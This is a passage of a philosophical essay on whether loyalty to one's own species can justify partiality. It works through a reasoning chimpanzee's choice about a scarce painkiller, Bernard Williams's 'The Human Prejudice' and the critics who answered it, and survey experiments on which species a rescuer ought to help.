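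A chimpanzee that reasoned like this might ignore the suffering of anyone it didn't love. Cottingham concedes that he has no argument for universal respect that every rational being would have to accept. He relies, as David Hume did, on the benevolent feelings that most humans happen to have. A reasoning chimpanzee might not have such feelings towards strangers of any species, and Cottingham's account would then give both patients little protection.

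He does limit what we may give to our favourites. An entrepreneur may make his nephew a director of the firm he built, but a pope may not make his nephew a cardinal, because the position isn't his to give away. The medicine cases leave open who owns the medicine. If the chimpanzee works for a clinic that treats anyone who comes, it may not put even its own brother first. If it owns the dose, it may give it to whoever matters most to it.

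The projects account has most trouble with a racist who has devoted his life to his race. McMahan objects that if caring more about some people were enough to justify favouring them, racists could easily defend favouring their own race. He thinks a mother may put her son first because she is his mother, and that she would have duties to him even if she didn't care about him. Lange mentions the reply that some projects are joint, so the people engaged in them owe something to one another. This reply may work for spouses, but a newborn baby has not yet joined in any project with its parents.

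A dog that has organised its life around a human has something very like a ground project, so on this account it would be allowed to treat him. The chimpanzee with the dose has no such reason to treat a chimpanzee it doesn't know, unless it has devoted itself to the welfare of chimpanzees everywhere. But a human who had devoted herself to chimpanzees would have the same reason to treat the stranger. So projects can sometimes justify partiality to a species, but the agent doesn't have to belong to it.

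### Shared histories

On another account, relationships themselves give us reasons for partiality. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that we have special responsibilities to people because we value our relationships with them for their own sake. Niko Kolodny, whose theory Brewer-Davis explains and criticises, tries to work out which relationships give us such reasons.

Kolodny compares two travellers. One gets help from many people along the road. He owes each of them gratitude, but once he has repaid them he can move on. The other gets the same help from a single companion and owes her a more open-ended concern. Kolodny calls the connection between these cases resonance. A long history of encounters with one person calls for a response like the one each encounter calls for, but that response also reflects that the encounters were all with the same person.

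This helps to explain why friends have special claims on us and members of our race do not, since most members of a race never meet. Trivial encounters don't create such claims, so you owe nothing special to someone you pass every morning as they get off a train and you get on. Harmful encounters call for different responses, such as resentment from the victim and reparation from the person who did the harm.

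Brewer-Davis thinks Kolodny has not explained why encounters matter. She suggests that people who deal with each other influence each other, and that this connects them psychologically. She also questions his treatment of pirates, whose relationships he excludes because they join together to harm outsiders. If one pirate has nursed another through scurvy, and the other has carved him a peg leg, they seem to owe each other something, regardless of what they owe the merchants they have robbed.

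Male chimpanzees that groom each other and then raid their neighbours are in much the same position as the pirates. If Brewer-Davis is right, a reasoning chimpanzee could owe loyalty to a fellow raider and still have to make amends to the survivors.

It would have no such reason to favour a chimpanzee it had never met. It might even have reason to favour the human if the other chimpanzee had attacked its family. Lange describes recent work on negative partiality, the idea that we may sometimes give an adversary's interests less weight than a stranger's. On this view, you might be allowed to give one unit of happiness to a stranger rather than three to someone who has been rude to you for no reason. Not everyone accepts this, and a chimpanzee that did would still need to know that the patient had been one of the attackers, since coming from the same community would not make it guilty.

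The dog has a long history with its human and none with the strange dog. On the relationship account, it may therefore treat the human rather than the other dog, and it might wrong the human if it didn't.

Kolodny also allows that sharing a situation or a personal history, such as having gone to the same school, can give people reasons to favour each other. Perhaps being a chimpanzee is a shared situation of this kind. Brewer-Davis has doubts about this part of the theory, and it is hard to apply to species. A woman who is grateful to her school might feel solidarity with others who went there because it helped them too, but it isn't clear what the corresponding attitude to being a chimpanzee would be. Shared situations are also too common. A chimpanzee that once had the same illness as the two patients would share that situation with both.

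Nations are a harder case because compatriots are mostly strangers, yet they have often done things together. In *The justification of national partiality*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka asks whether we ought to care equally about the members of every nation. He gives weight to a nation's shared history, in which citizens may, for example, have built a public health service together. A species can have a little shared history too. Humans from many countries worked together to eradicate smallpox, and that might be a bond between those who took part. But chimpanzees have never done anything together as a species, and the human who needs the painkiller may have contributed nothing to eradicating smallpox.

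Even when a relationship is real, outsiders may have a complaint. Lange imagines three people, A, B and C, who owe one another the same help. A and B then become friends. They already have the benefits of friendship, and now they also put each other before C whenever they can't help everyone. Defenders of associative duties reply that A and B owe each other more without owing C any less. But if A has only one dose of a medicine that B and C both need, C still goes without it. If sharing a species were also such a relationship, and humans owned the medicine, every other animal would be in C's position.

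### The individual who is loved

Someone who runs into a burning house to save his parents is probably thinking about them rather than about the value of his relationship with them. Simon Keller, a philosopher who defends the individuals view, takes this as a clue to what justifies partiality.

Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* gives an example of two burning houses, one with your parents inside and the other with two strangers. You have time to save the people in only one. On the projects account, you may choose your parents because they are yours, and on the relationship account, because they are your parents. Keller would say you may choose them because they are Mike and Jean.

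Strangers may be just as valuable as your parents, Mike and Jean, so Keller has to explain why your parents' value gives you a special reason to favour them. Part of his explanation is that it is good for people to have someone who cares about them in particular. He calls this a special good, which only certain people can provide. Anyone can see that it would be good for Jean to have her son's love, but only her son can give it. Their relationship puts him in a position to respond to her value in this way.

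Lange reports that some critics think Keller explains partiality away. They object that he in effect denies that strangers had a claim in the first place, rather than showing why loved ones come before them. Loeschke (2014), in *Partiality, Agent-Relative Reasons, and the Individuals View*, also questions the argument from what we think about when we act. He distinguishes reasons for being partial from reasons that come from already being partial. A son who thinks only of Jean shows how someone who loves her is moved to act, but this doesn't settle whether he was entitled to favour her.

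The dog can give its human a special good, since he presumably wants affection from his own dog and not just any dog. The chimpanzee has no such connection with either stranger. A sick chimpanzee might be comforted by care from its own kind, which could be a reason for the chimpanzee to sit with the patient, but the painkiller works equally well whoever provides it. The comfort would also depend on the patient's upbringing. The elderly dogs in the kennel experiment were calmer with their human caretaker than with their own littermates.

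### Partial habits that benefit everyone

An impartialist can accept nearly all of this favouritism without thinking that anyone's interests count for more. The American philosopher Peter Railton holds that our reasons are to promote everyone's good, but that we often do this best by being partial to the people close to us. Parents usually know what their children need and are there to provide it. If everyone tried to look after all children equally, most children would probably get worse care.

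McMahan gives a similar defence of love. A life without it would be terribly poor, and nobody can love everyone equally. Someone who tried would have to bear the death of a loved one every day. McMahan thinks that even the people who suffer most from a lack of love would prefer a world where each person is loved by a few to one where everyone cares equally about everyone. So we have to allow the partiality that comes with love.

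This account fits awkwardly with how we think about the people we love. A mother who looked after her son because doing so was best for the world would have what Williams called "one thought too many". Railton can reply that she need not think about the world while caring for him, since her habit may work better if she doesn't. But her partiality would still be justified only by its results. As Lange observes, the account gives her no real permission to do less good than she could, since it requires her to be partial when that is best for everyone and doesn't allow it otherwise.

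Some people might defend species loyalty on the same grounds, because it leads us to protect the most vulnerable humans, including those with severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan replies that it also leads us to treat animals as if their interests hardly mattered. He compares the number of severely disabled people who benefit with the number of animals who suffer, and doubts that the overall effect is good. The animals are far more numerous. Engel quotes Bernstein's figure of some 11 billion animals killed each year on factory farms in the United States alone.

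Species loyalty does not cause all of those deaths, since people also eat meat because they like it and it is cheap. A mild preference for humans in emergencies would do much less damage than the attitude McMahan describes. His argument is therefore strongest against species partiality as people now practise it. But a defender of the mild preference would have to show that it protects disabled people in a way that concern for them as individuals does not.

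The balance might be different for chimpanzees. Real chimpanzees are loyal to their own communities and sometimes kill members of neighbouring ones. If reasoning chimpanzees taught their young to be loyal to all chimpanzees, fewer of them might die in raids, and an impartialist could welcome this. She would prefer a habit that also protected gorillas and humans, if chimpanzees could acquire one. Even if they couldn't, she would defend species loyalty only because of the harm it prevented, and she would stop defending it if the chimpanzees united to attack another species.

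### The human family

The phrase "the human family" suggests another argument. *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* sets it out in order to reject it:

1. Even the most distantly related living humans are closely enough related to have a substantial moral reason to help each other.
2. The more distant relation between a human and any animal gives no such reason, or a much weaker one.
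3. So every human has a substantial reason, based on ancestry, to help every other human, and at most a much weaker one to help any animal.

Unlike an appeal to rationality, this argument covers newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities. A reasoning chimpanzee could use the same argument to favour chimpanzees, and a reasoning dog could use it to favour a dog it does not know.

We measure how closely two individuals are related by counting the generations from one up to their most recent common ancestor and down to the other. The distance is 2 for siblings, 4 for first cousins and 16 for seventh cousins. It is 102 for fiftieth cousins, the most distantly related living humans on the estimate given earlier.

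Suppose that a seventh cousin you have never met comes to your door. He is in serious financial trouble through no fault of his own, and a large loan from you would probably get him out of it. In a second case, everything is the same except that the man has no ancestors. Scientists made him as an infant out of nonliving material, and he was adopted by mistake and grew up like anyone else. If all life on Earth has a single origin, you are more closely related to a cabbage than to him. Yet you seem to have just as much reason to lend him the money.

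If that is right, a distance of 16 gives you almost no reason to help. Such reasons very plausibly never get stronger as the distance increases, so a distance of 102 gives you almost no reason either, and the first premise is false.

A long-lost brother's claim is harder to dismiss, because many people would think they had more reason to help him than to help the man without ancestors, even if they had never known they had a brother. One possible reply is that ancestry matters between siblings but far less between seventh cousins. The paper also offers an impartialist explanation. Helping your brother supports a custom that gives most people a few others who are devoted to them, which does people a great deal of good. A custom of slightly favouring seventh cousins would do much less good, probably not enough to make up for the times when someone needier went without help. This is partly a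 guess about human psychology, but it seems reasonable.

The argument does not rule out that distant ancestry gives us a very weak reason for partiality. In the medicine case, where both strangers would benefit equally, a chimpanzee could use that reason to break the tie. But the reason would be too weak to justify giving the other chimpanzee one hour of relief instead of giving the human ten. The dog's years with its human would easily outweigh its remote kinship with the unfamiliar dog.

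### Armies and headaches

Bernstein denies that human interests come first for every impartial agent, but he accepts that members of some groups may favour one another. According to Engel, Bernstein sets two conditions for this. The group must have honourable goals and pursue them by virtuous means, and the member who favours another must be actively committed to those goals and means. Bernstein thinks that the US Army meets the first condition, and that an army doctor committed to its goals and means may therefore treat a wounded soldier before a US Navy sailor with an identical wound.

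Engel finds this repugnant and offers a counterexample. He belongs to the American Philosophical Association and supports its goals, which he considers noble. Mark, another member, has a headache, and so does Sam, a sociologist. Engel has one aspirin that he can't divide. He thinks Mark's membership gives him no reason to prefer Mark, and that he should draw lots.

Most people would probably agree about the aspirin, but membership may still matter in other cases. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that some ties give us reasons only in the setting to which they belong. I may have a reason to support a colleague's work at the job we share, but not his work in a second job elsewhere. Likewise, membership might give Engel a reason to help Mark with a conference, which is the sort of thing the association is for, but not with a headache. It is harder to object to the choice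 of Bernstein's doctor on these grounds, because treating the wounded is part of what an army does. If we still object, as Engel does, it may be because we think a doctor ought to treat patients according to their wounds.

Neither chimpanzees nor humans meet Bernstein's conditions as a species, because a species has no goals that its members could commit to. A chimpanzee community comes closer, since its members defend a territory together, but killing a neighbour's infants is not a virtuous means of defending it. A rescue dog and its handler who search for people buried by avalanches are a better example, if we can call two individuals a group. But if Engel is right, even their work together would not entitle the dog to give the handler a painkiller, and the dog would have to appeal to their companionship instead.

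### Solidarity among chimpanzees

The accounts give different results as we move along McMahan's scale:

| What justifies partiality | Family and friends | Nation | Race | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's projects | Yes, if they are central to the agent's life | Yes, for a committed patriot | Hard to exclude for a committed racist | Only for those who have made it their cause, whatever their own species |
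| The relationship | Yes | Perhaps, through a shared history | Not from race alone | No, unless being of a species is a shared situation that matters |
| The individual | Yes | Hardly, since most compatriots are strangers | No | No |
| Benefits to everyone | Yes | Depends on the effects | Usually harmful | Harmful as humans now practise it |

A defender of species partiality might reply that the narrower ties are enough. Most people's relatives and friends are human, so someone who favours them will nearly always favour humans. Jaquet argues in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. If friendship is what matters, it justifies favouring friends, including a dog you have lived with for ten years, but not a human you have never met.

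One kind of group loyalty might give the chimpanzee a reason to favour the other chimpanzee. McMahan makes an exception to his judgement about race for solidarity among members of a race that suffers discrimination or oppression. Humans have hunted chimpanzees, cut down their forests and used them in laboratories. A reasoning chimpanzee that knew this might feel the same solidarity with a chimpanzee stranger whom humans had mistreated, and it might be justified in giving that stranger the dose. Humans could not claim the same permission, because chimpanzees have not oppressed them. A chimpanzee acting out of this solidarity would have as much reason to help a gorilla that had lost its forest.

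## Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to human beings

Theories of partiality try to explain what justifies favouring someone, and nearly all of them give little support to favouring someone because they share our species. Bernard Williams doubted that loyalty to human beings needs such a justification, just as he thought that a husband who looks for one before saving his wife has "one thought too many". He explained why in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after he died in 2003. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends the lecture point by point against Singer and against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who rejects its conclusions but calls it the most sophisticated defence of its kind.

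### Important to whom?

Williams starts with an old assumption, that human beings have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Many Renaissance writers thought this importance was great. Martin Luther thought that human beings were wretched sinners, but also that God cared enormously about their wretchedness. Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how small the Earth is and how short our time on it is, seemed to think our importance was tiny. Williams thinks they were all mistaken, because in his view there is no cosmic point of view from which we could be either important or insignificant.

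Williams holds that human beings are important from our own point of view. Someone who saves a child before a dog may believe only that the child matters more to us, without believing that children matter more in an absolute sense. Williams is therefore not a species-absolutist, because his view does not require a chimpanzee or a Martian to put humans first.

Like Williams, Korsgaard denies that humans are more important from every point of view, but she thinks that anyone who values her own good is committed to valuing the good of every creature. Williams thinks that our values grow out of human life, so it is unsurprising that human beings have a special place in them. His account explains why we have such values, but a critic can still ask whether we ought to keep them.

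### "It's a human being" as a reason

Williams answers the objection that "she's human" is no better a reason than "he's white" by looking at how people actually defended racism and sexism. When pressed for a justification, hardly anyone thought it enough to mention race or sex. Defenders said instead that black people were less intelligent or that women had weaker characters. These claims would at least have been relevant to jobs and votes if they had been true, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped keep the system in place.

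Williams thinks we don't seem to need a further reason to back up "it's a human being". When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like. We could point out that humans have language, literature and technology, but Williams can't see how this explains why we eat other animals and not one another. The explanation would work only if it were simply better for literature to flourish than for pigs to flourish, and that idea brings back the cosmic point of view. He adds that we poison insects, although they are as amazing as anything evolution has produced.

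Singer thinks that killing a person is especially serious because persons are rational and aware of themselves over time. On this view, which Savulescu broadly shares and calls personism, we have to check whether each individual has these properties. Williams asks Singer the same question, why self-awareness should be morally relevant if being human is not. We value self-awareness, but we value human beings too. According to the University of Oregon's description of the lecture, *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says that it is the critics who try to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

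But a critic need not do this. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that people who side with animals also judge from a human point of view. They can start from the badness of suffering, just as Williams starts from the importance of human beings. Grau more or less accepts this when he says that the values of someone who values rationality but not humanity have no firmer foundation than his own. If so, the absence of a cosmic point of view gives neither side an advantage.

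Savulescu rejects Williams's contrast between favouring humans and racism. He argues that a racist could say "he's white" and give no further reason, and that people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, and that a fact about us can be deep without being necessary. This is a fair reading of Williams, but Savulescu's imaginary racist is plainly wrong even though he treats his preference as basic, so treating a preference as basic can't be enough to make it acceptable. Williams himself concedes that the contrast doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice.

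Williams gives another reason for distinguishing racism from favouring human beings. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Williams thinks that this is the only question about animals, since they can't demand or understand a justification, and so human beings will always have to act as their trustees.

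### Savulescu on biology and motives

Savulescu's most frequent complaint is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom, and neither matters morally. He imagines discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not mind much, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us.

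Grau denies that "human being" is a purely biological idea, and replies that the silicon people would count as human in the everyday sense. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau reports that she too thinks Williams had more than biology in mind. This reading answers the charge of arbitrariness. But if our silicon neighbours are human although they share no ancestors with us, it must be largely because of how they live and talk with us, and a chimpanzee that could do the same might then have some claim to be included.

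Savulescu also objects to Williams's general theory of reasons. Williams held that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead you to it from what already moves you. Savulescu protests that such a theory rules nothing out, since parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. He believes that someone's pain gives us a reason to relieve it, whatever we want.

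According to Grau, this makes Williams's theory sound cruder than it is. A person's motives include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as current desires, and imagination can change all of them. Indifferent parents may have a reason to care if reflection could lead them to care. Grau adds that if some reasons don't depend on our motives, a reason to care about human beings might be one of them. He seems right that the dispute over theories of reasons doesn't settle whether we may put humans first.

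### The Impartial Observer

Utilitarians sometimes explain impartiality by imagining an observer who knows everything and cares equally about everyone. Williams takes the simplest version, in which the observer wants as little suffering as possible. The observer is meant to correct our own sympathy, which is weaker for those who are far away or outside our family, nation or species.

One difficulty is that wild animals cause one another a great deal of suffering, and if the observer is our guide, we should apparently try to stop them. Utilitarians reply that we have better uses for our time. Williams finds this reply feeble because he thinks there is something crazy about the idea of policing nature. Grau notes that McMahan, by contrast, is inclined to accept that we have reason to want carnivorous species to die out.

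Williams's deeper objection concerns what it would be like to be the observer. He asks us to imagine feeling the pain of every living creature as vividly as our own, even for a few seconds. He calls this "an unendurable nightmare", and thinks that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet. He therefore sees our inability to care equally about all suffering as "a condition of our existence and our sanity" rather than a defect. In his view, we have good reasons to extend our sympathy to animals, but we find those reasons within human life. He points out that the dictionary definition of "humane" includes kindness to animals.

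Singer replied in 2009 that Williams had attacked a straw man. He argued that a utilitarian's observer would take in happiness as well as suffering, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to choose destruction. Savulescu makes the same objection. Grau thinks Williams simplified the observer on purpose and that his point also applies to the other versions. He argues that someone who felt all the world's pain would get little consolation from feeling its pleasures too. Grau compares this to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would create a world where everyone was happy in the end, if it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not.

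Grau may be right about what the observer would feel, but equal consideration is only a principle for choosing. A nurse with one painkiller and two patients can give them equal weight without feeling either patient's pain, and she would probably choose worse if she felt both. The same is true of the chimpanzee with the dose. The nightmare also has little to do with species, since feeling the pain of eight billion human beings would be just as unbearable. Williams has a good argument against trying to feel everyone's suffering equally, but if it also entitled us to put humans before animals, it would equally entitle us to put our neighbours before other humans.

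### The aliens

No animal can argue with us about how we treat it, so Williams imagines visitors from another planet who can. Some cases are easy. If they want to eat us, he thinks we should defend ourselves and that it would be crazy to debate their rights. If they have come to help, in ways we recognise as help, there is no problem either.

The case would be harder if the visitors were kind but revolting. Williams describes visitors whose faces seem to be full of worms and who want to live "rather closely with us". They might also want to make the world more disgusting by our standards. In another version, they are reasonably good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that strong attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some other peculiarities.

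Williams expects some humans would collaborate and others would resist under a slogan such as "Stand up for human beings". He compares the resisters to Basque separatists defending the identity of their people. Their slogan would be an ethical appeal based on loyalty to one's species. He says we already have this idea of loyalty and use it whenever we favour people because they are human. We never have to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could use the same idea in favour of a different species.

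The collaborators might appeal to principles that they share with the visitors. Williams points out that even if every rational being accepted the same principles, these might not settle how two very different species should live together. The two species might at best promise not to attack each other and stay well apart. But if they had to live together, our prejudices might well be wrong under the shared principles.

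In a more extreme version of the case, the aliens are wise and fair, know our history, and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who want to judge by principles that hold for every rational being might have to agree. If they were reluctant, they could not be sure that this was more than another selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

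Singer answers that he would be on "the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever find that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. If it really were, he says, we should resist the tribal instinct to defend our species and accept the verdict. Savulescu allows that people might fight back out of self-interest, which can give them reasons that compete with moral ones. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance.

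Some universal moralities can justify resisting the aliens. If you believe that no person may be killed for the greater good, you can justify fighting them without mentioning your species. You would object just as strongly if they planned to remove some other peaceful civilisation on a planet you had never heard of. Most people would object to that, and loyalty to humanity can't explain why. The gentler aliens who only want to improve us are harder to refuse on this ground, though a right to run our own lives would help. So Williams's argument is a serious problem for utilitarians, but much less of one for people who reject species partiality and believe in individual rights.

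The story does show that loyalty to one's species makes sense as an ethical idea, and that people can defend humanity against a threat without believing that humanity has cosmic importance. It is a poor guide to how we should treat animals, who don't threaten us in this way. Williams observes that critically minded people tend to accept group loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones, but he leaves open why. Humans are the subordinate group in the story, but in reality we dominate every other species, and we use that power on farms and in laboratories as well as in rescues from burning buildings.

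### Helping humans and harming animals

McMahan wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams. He was already a vegetarian and came to think that there were no good arguments for eating meat, but for years he added that Williams must have one. After Williams's death, a friend sent him the lecture. In the memoir *Bernard Williams*, McMahan calls the lecture "a profound disappointment", or perhaps, given his own views, a relief.

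McMahan's main objection is that special relations affect our reasons to help far more than our reasons not to harm. A father has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than to protect a stranger. But if he learned that the boy was not his son, his reason not to kill him would be hardly any weaker. McMahan says the same of a human being whose mind is no more developed than an animal's. If we discovered that he did not belong to our species, our reason not to torment him would be almost as strong as before. Loyalty to humans could therefore justify rescuing them first, but not the harm we do to animals. McMahan also complains that Williams never asks how much weight shared species should carry as a relation, since McMahan ranks it with race.

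The American philosopher Cora Diamond disagrees with this reading. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), she argues that Singer and McMahan both misunderstand the lecture, and connects it with Williams's wider criticism of moral theories. She has a point about McMahan, who treats the lecture as a case against vegetarians. Williams doesn't argue in it that we may eat animals. He says that opponents of speciesism are often right to condemn particular policies and wrong only about the framework they use to do so.

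Even so, McMahan's objection is hard to avoid. Williams says that we draw a line round human beings when we decide what we are prepared to do, and his examples include eating meat and spraying insects as well as rescuing people. If the line is based on loyalty, anyone who accepts it needs to explain how loyalty could make it acceptable to kill those outside it. Williams does not explain this, so his argument is not enough to defend factory farming.

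More recently, Bray (2025) argues in *Williams’ Account of Positive Obligation and Speciesism* that if Williams's own account of when we are obliged to help others gives us duties towards animals in danger, it threatens his defence of speciesism. Such duties would certainly conflict with a speciesism on which we owe animals nothing. But Williams counts concern for animals as part of a humane outlook, and we can have a duty to pull a dog out of a river and still go to a drowning child first.

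### Partiality for humanity

Savulescu later looked for something defensible in the idea he had attacked. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) ask whether loyalty to our species could be a reason not to use technology to change human nature. They begin with a version of Williams's burning building in which we learn that the human beings trapped inside are permanently unconscious. We would feel much less need to send every available rescuer, which suggests that in Williams's version we were responding to persons and not just to human beings.

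They then compare two choices, in each of which there is time to save only one individual:

- In one room is a permanently unconscious human, and in another a kindly alien with all the mental capacities of a person. They think we must save the alien.
- In one room is an ordinary human, and in another the same alien. Here they find it plausible that we may save the human.

If Pugh and colleagues are right about the second choice, being human can count for something when both individuals are persons. They suggest that this is because of shared history, since species membership by itself seems to them morally unimportant. We share part of our past with chimpanzees, but only other humans share the part in which we developed the capacities that set us apart from other animals. This history gives us only very weak reasons to favour humans, and they apply only after we have met our stricter duties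 to persons of any species. Pugh and colleagues are tentative even about this, and admit that if their account fails, partiality for humanity may be no better than racism.

The appeal to history faces a difficulty because two human strangers have done nothing together, though their ancestors may have. We also share much of the relevant past with Neanderthals, so the appeal may not give us a reason to favour another human over Ned, a Neanderthal.

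Grau does not accept that persons are all we care about. When Savulescu cites our readiness to let people with severe brain damage die, Grau replies, with an example from a 1978 essay by Diamond, that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse is not a person and has no interests in the ordinary sense. Jaquet, who opposes speciesism, likewise argues that people do discriminate by species, which some philosophers have begun to doubt. But Grau and Savulescu may each be right about some of our practices, since we can value both persons and human beings.

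Pugh and colleagues also discuss the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it reasonable to prefer an existing valuable thing to a better replacement. A family may keep a rickety dining table because of the conversations they have had round it. Cohen thought that we have a similar reason to preserve human beings, faults and all, because "they are us". This gives us another reason to refuse Williams's aliens if they offer to replace us with something better. The argument is less relevant to medicine, because giving a chimpanzee a painkiller doesn't replace humanity with anything.

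The philosopher Kieran Setiya defends a stronger view in *Humanism* (2019). On his account, the fact that someone is human gives us a reason for concern that we have for no other animal, and humans can claim rights against us that animals cannot. His view also respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities. Someone who accepts Pugh and colleagues' approach would need another way to protect those whose disabilities leave them without the capacities of a person. But if humans have special rights as well as our special affection, a defender of this view must also explain whether a reasoning chimpanzee would have to respect those rights or whether they hold only against other humans.

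### A chimpanzee prejudice

Williams's argument seems to apply to a reasoning chimpanzee as well as to us. There is no cosmic point of view from which chimpanzees matter less than humans, and chimpanzees could matter more to one another than humans do to them. If "it's a human being" is a sufficient reason for a human to favour someone, a reasoning chimpanzee could apparently give "it's a chimpanzee" as a sufficient reason too.

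However, Williams defended a loyalty that people already have, while Nozick defended a general principle that covers every species. Real chimpanzees are loyal to their communities, so a chimpanzee that gained the ability to reason overnight might expect its companions to accept "he's one of our group" without further explanation. If it said "she's a chimpanzee" about a stranger from the next valley, they might well ask what that had to do with it, as Williams says we do when someone appeals to race alone.

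Reasoning chimpanzees could develop such a loyalty. They might begin to rescue strangers and to think of themselves as one people, especially if humans threatened all of them. After a few generations, "she's a chimpanzee" might serve as a reason for them, as "it's a human being" does for us, and Williams would then have no basis for ranking our loyalty above theirs. A reasoning dog is less likely to develop a prejudice in favour of dogs. It lives among people, so its idea of "one of us" would probably include its household and leave out most dogs.

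On Williams's theory of reasons, the chimpanzee's motivations determine whether it has any reason to give the human the dose. If it had no sympathy for humans and could not come to feel any through sound reflection, it would have no reason to help him. But captive chimpanzees caught yawns from humans they had never met. A chimpanzee that noticed this sort of sympathy in itself could think about it and extend it, as Williams says we can extend ours.

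Williams distinguished our attitude to animals from racism partly because animals can't answer back, but a reasoning chimpanzee could. A human who went on discussing what to do about chimpanzees without consulting it would resemble the white man in Williams's example. The chimpanzee would also complicate Williams's "we", by which he means those who raise the question of how to live and discuss it with others. He says that they are human beings, which is true at present, but the chimpanzee would take part in the discussion without being human.

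Suppose a human and the chimpanzee jointly own the single dose of medicine, and each wants to give it to the patient of its own species because of that shared species. Each can understand the other's loyalty, and neither can call it a mistake about what matters to the universe, but neither has given the other a reason to give way. To agree, they would need considerations that matter to them both, such as which patient is in more pain. Williams allows for this when he supposes that the collaborators might use arguments they share with the aliens.

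To a reasoning chimpanzee, humans might also look like the aliens in the story. We are more powerful than chimpanzees and decide where they live, whether they breed and when to use them in experiments, sometimes with good intentions. If humans proposed to take one of its companions for a medical trial that would do a great deal of good, the chimpanzee could call on others to stand up for chimpanzees. A human who had resisted the aliens in the name of humanity could still oppose the chimpanzee, but he would have to admit that it was doing what he had done.

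## What people think a chimpanzee should do

Williams's defence of loyalty to human beings rests partly on the claim that people treat "it's a human being" as reason enough to help. Caviola and colleagues tested whether people think this way, and whether they would accept the same loyalty from an animal, in six online experiments with 2,217 participants. Two of the experiments varied the species of the rescuer.

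### The locked laboratory

In the first of these two experiments, 394 participants read about scientists studying problem-solving in clever chimpanzees and humans with cognitive impairments, who worked side by side. The humans and chimpanzees had similar abilities, including a basic sense of right and wrong. An accident then locked some of them inside the building, and only one individual, the rescuer, could get food to them. Some participants read that the rescuer was a human and others that it was a chimpanzee. All the participants then said whom the rescuer ought to feed.

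When participants had to pick one group, 79 per cent said the human should feed the humans, and 60 per cent said the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees. Most people therefore seem to accept species-relativism, but the same participants' answers on a 7-point scale support it less clearly. On this scale, 1 meant that feeding the rescuer's own species was much more right, 4 meant that either was equally right, and 7 meant that feeding the other species was much more right. The average for the human rescuer was 2.90, clearly in favour of feeding the humans. For the chimpanzee it was 3.85, which is not significantly different from 4. The first question had no neutral answer, so some of the 60 per cent may have thought the two choices were about equally right. The chimpanzee's average could also be near 4 because some people firmly backed feeding the chimpanzees and others firmly backed feeding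 the humans.

An answer of 4 is ambiguous. Someone who thinks a chimpanzee has a duty to put chimpanzees first should answer below 4, but someone who accepts only Nozick's permission could answer 4, meaning that both choices are equally right, because on that view the chimpanzee does no wrong by feeding either group. The average of 3.85 is therefore evidence against a widespread belief in the duty, but hardly against belief in the permission.

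Each participant answered for only one rescuer, so we can't count the relativists directly. If the two groups of participants were otherwise alike, between 39 and 60 per cent would have told each rescuer to feed its own species, and between 19 and 40 per cent would have told both to feed the humans, as a species-absolutist should.

Caviola and colleagues excluded 109 of the 503 people they recruited, for failing an attention check or a question about what they had been asked. On that question, 14 per cent thought they had been judging whether a human or a chimpanzee was more moral, and 6 per cent thought they had been predicting what the rescuer would do. The final sample had 226 people in the human condition and 168 in the chimpanzee condition. If the two groups started out the same size, most of the excluded people had read about the chimpanzee, perhaps because the question of what a chimpanzee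 ought to do is harder to take seriously. The researchers found the same pattern of results when they included everyone.

### Atlans and Bredlans

People's opinions about chimpanzees could affect their answers, so the second experiment used two invented alien species, Atlans and Bredlans, with minds as advanced as ours. The rescuer was a human for 104 participants and an Atlan for 110. Each participant considered three pairs of individuals, and the rescuer could help only one individual in each pair.

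| Who needs help | Rescuer | Help the first | Flip a coin | Help the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Atlan | Human | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human or Atlan | Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Human | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Atlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Human or Bredlan | Human | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Human or Bredlan | Atlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

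The choice between an Atlan and a Bredlan is the best test of relativism because favouritism towards humans can't affect it. Nearly everyone thought a human should flip a coin to decide which alien to help. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 45.5 per cent thought it should help the other Atlan. The two aliens had equally good minds, so these participants presumably thought that sharing a species gave the rescuer a reason to help the other Atlan.

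Absolutism shows most clearly when an Atlan must choose between a human and a Bredlan, neither of which is its own kind. Most participants said it should flip a coin, and the rest chose the human only slightly more often than the Bredlan. Participants favoured humans more when the choice included a member of the rescuer's own species, with 55.8 per cent saying a human should put a human before an Atlan but only 40.1 per cent saying an Atlan should put an Atlan before a human. The researchers expected religious participants to be more absolutist, but found no link.

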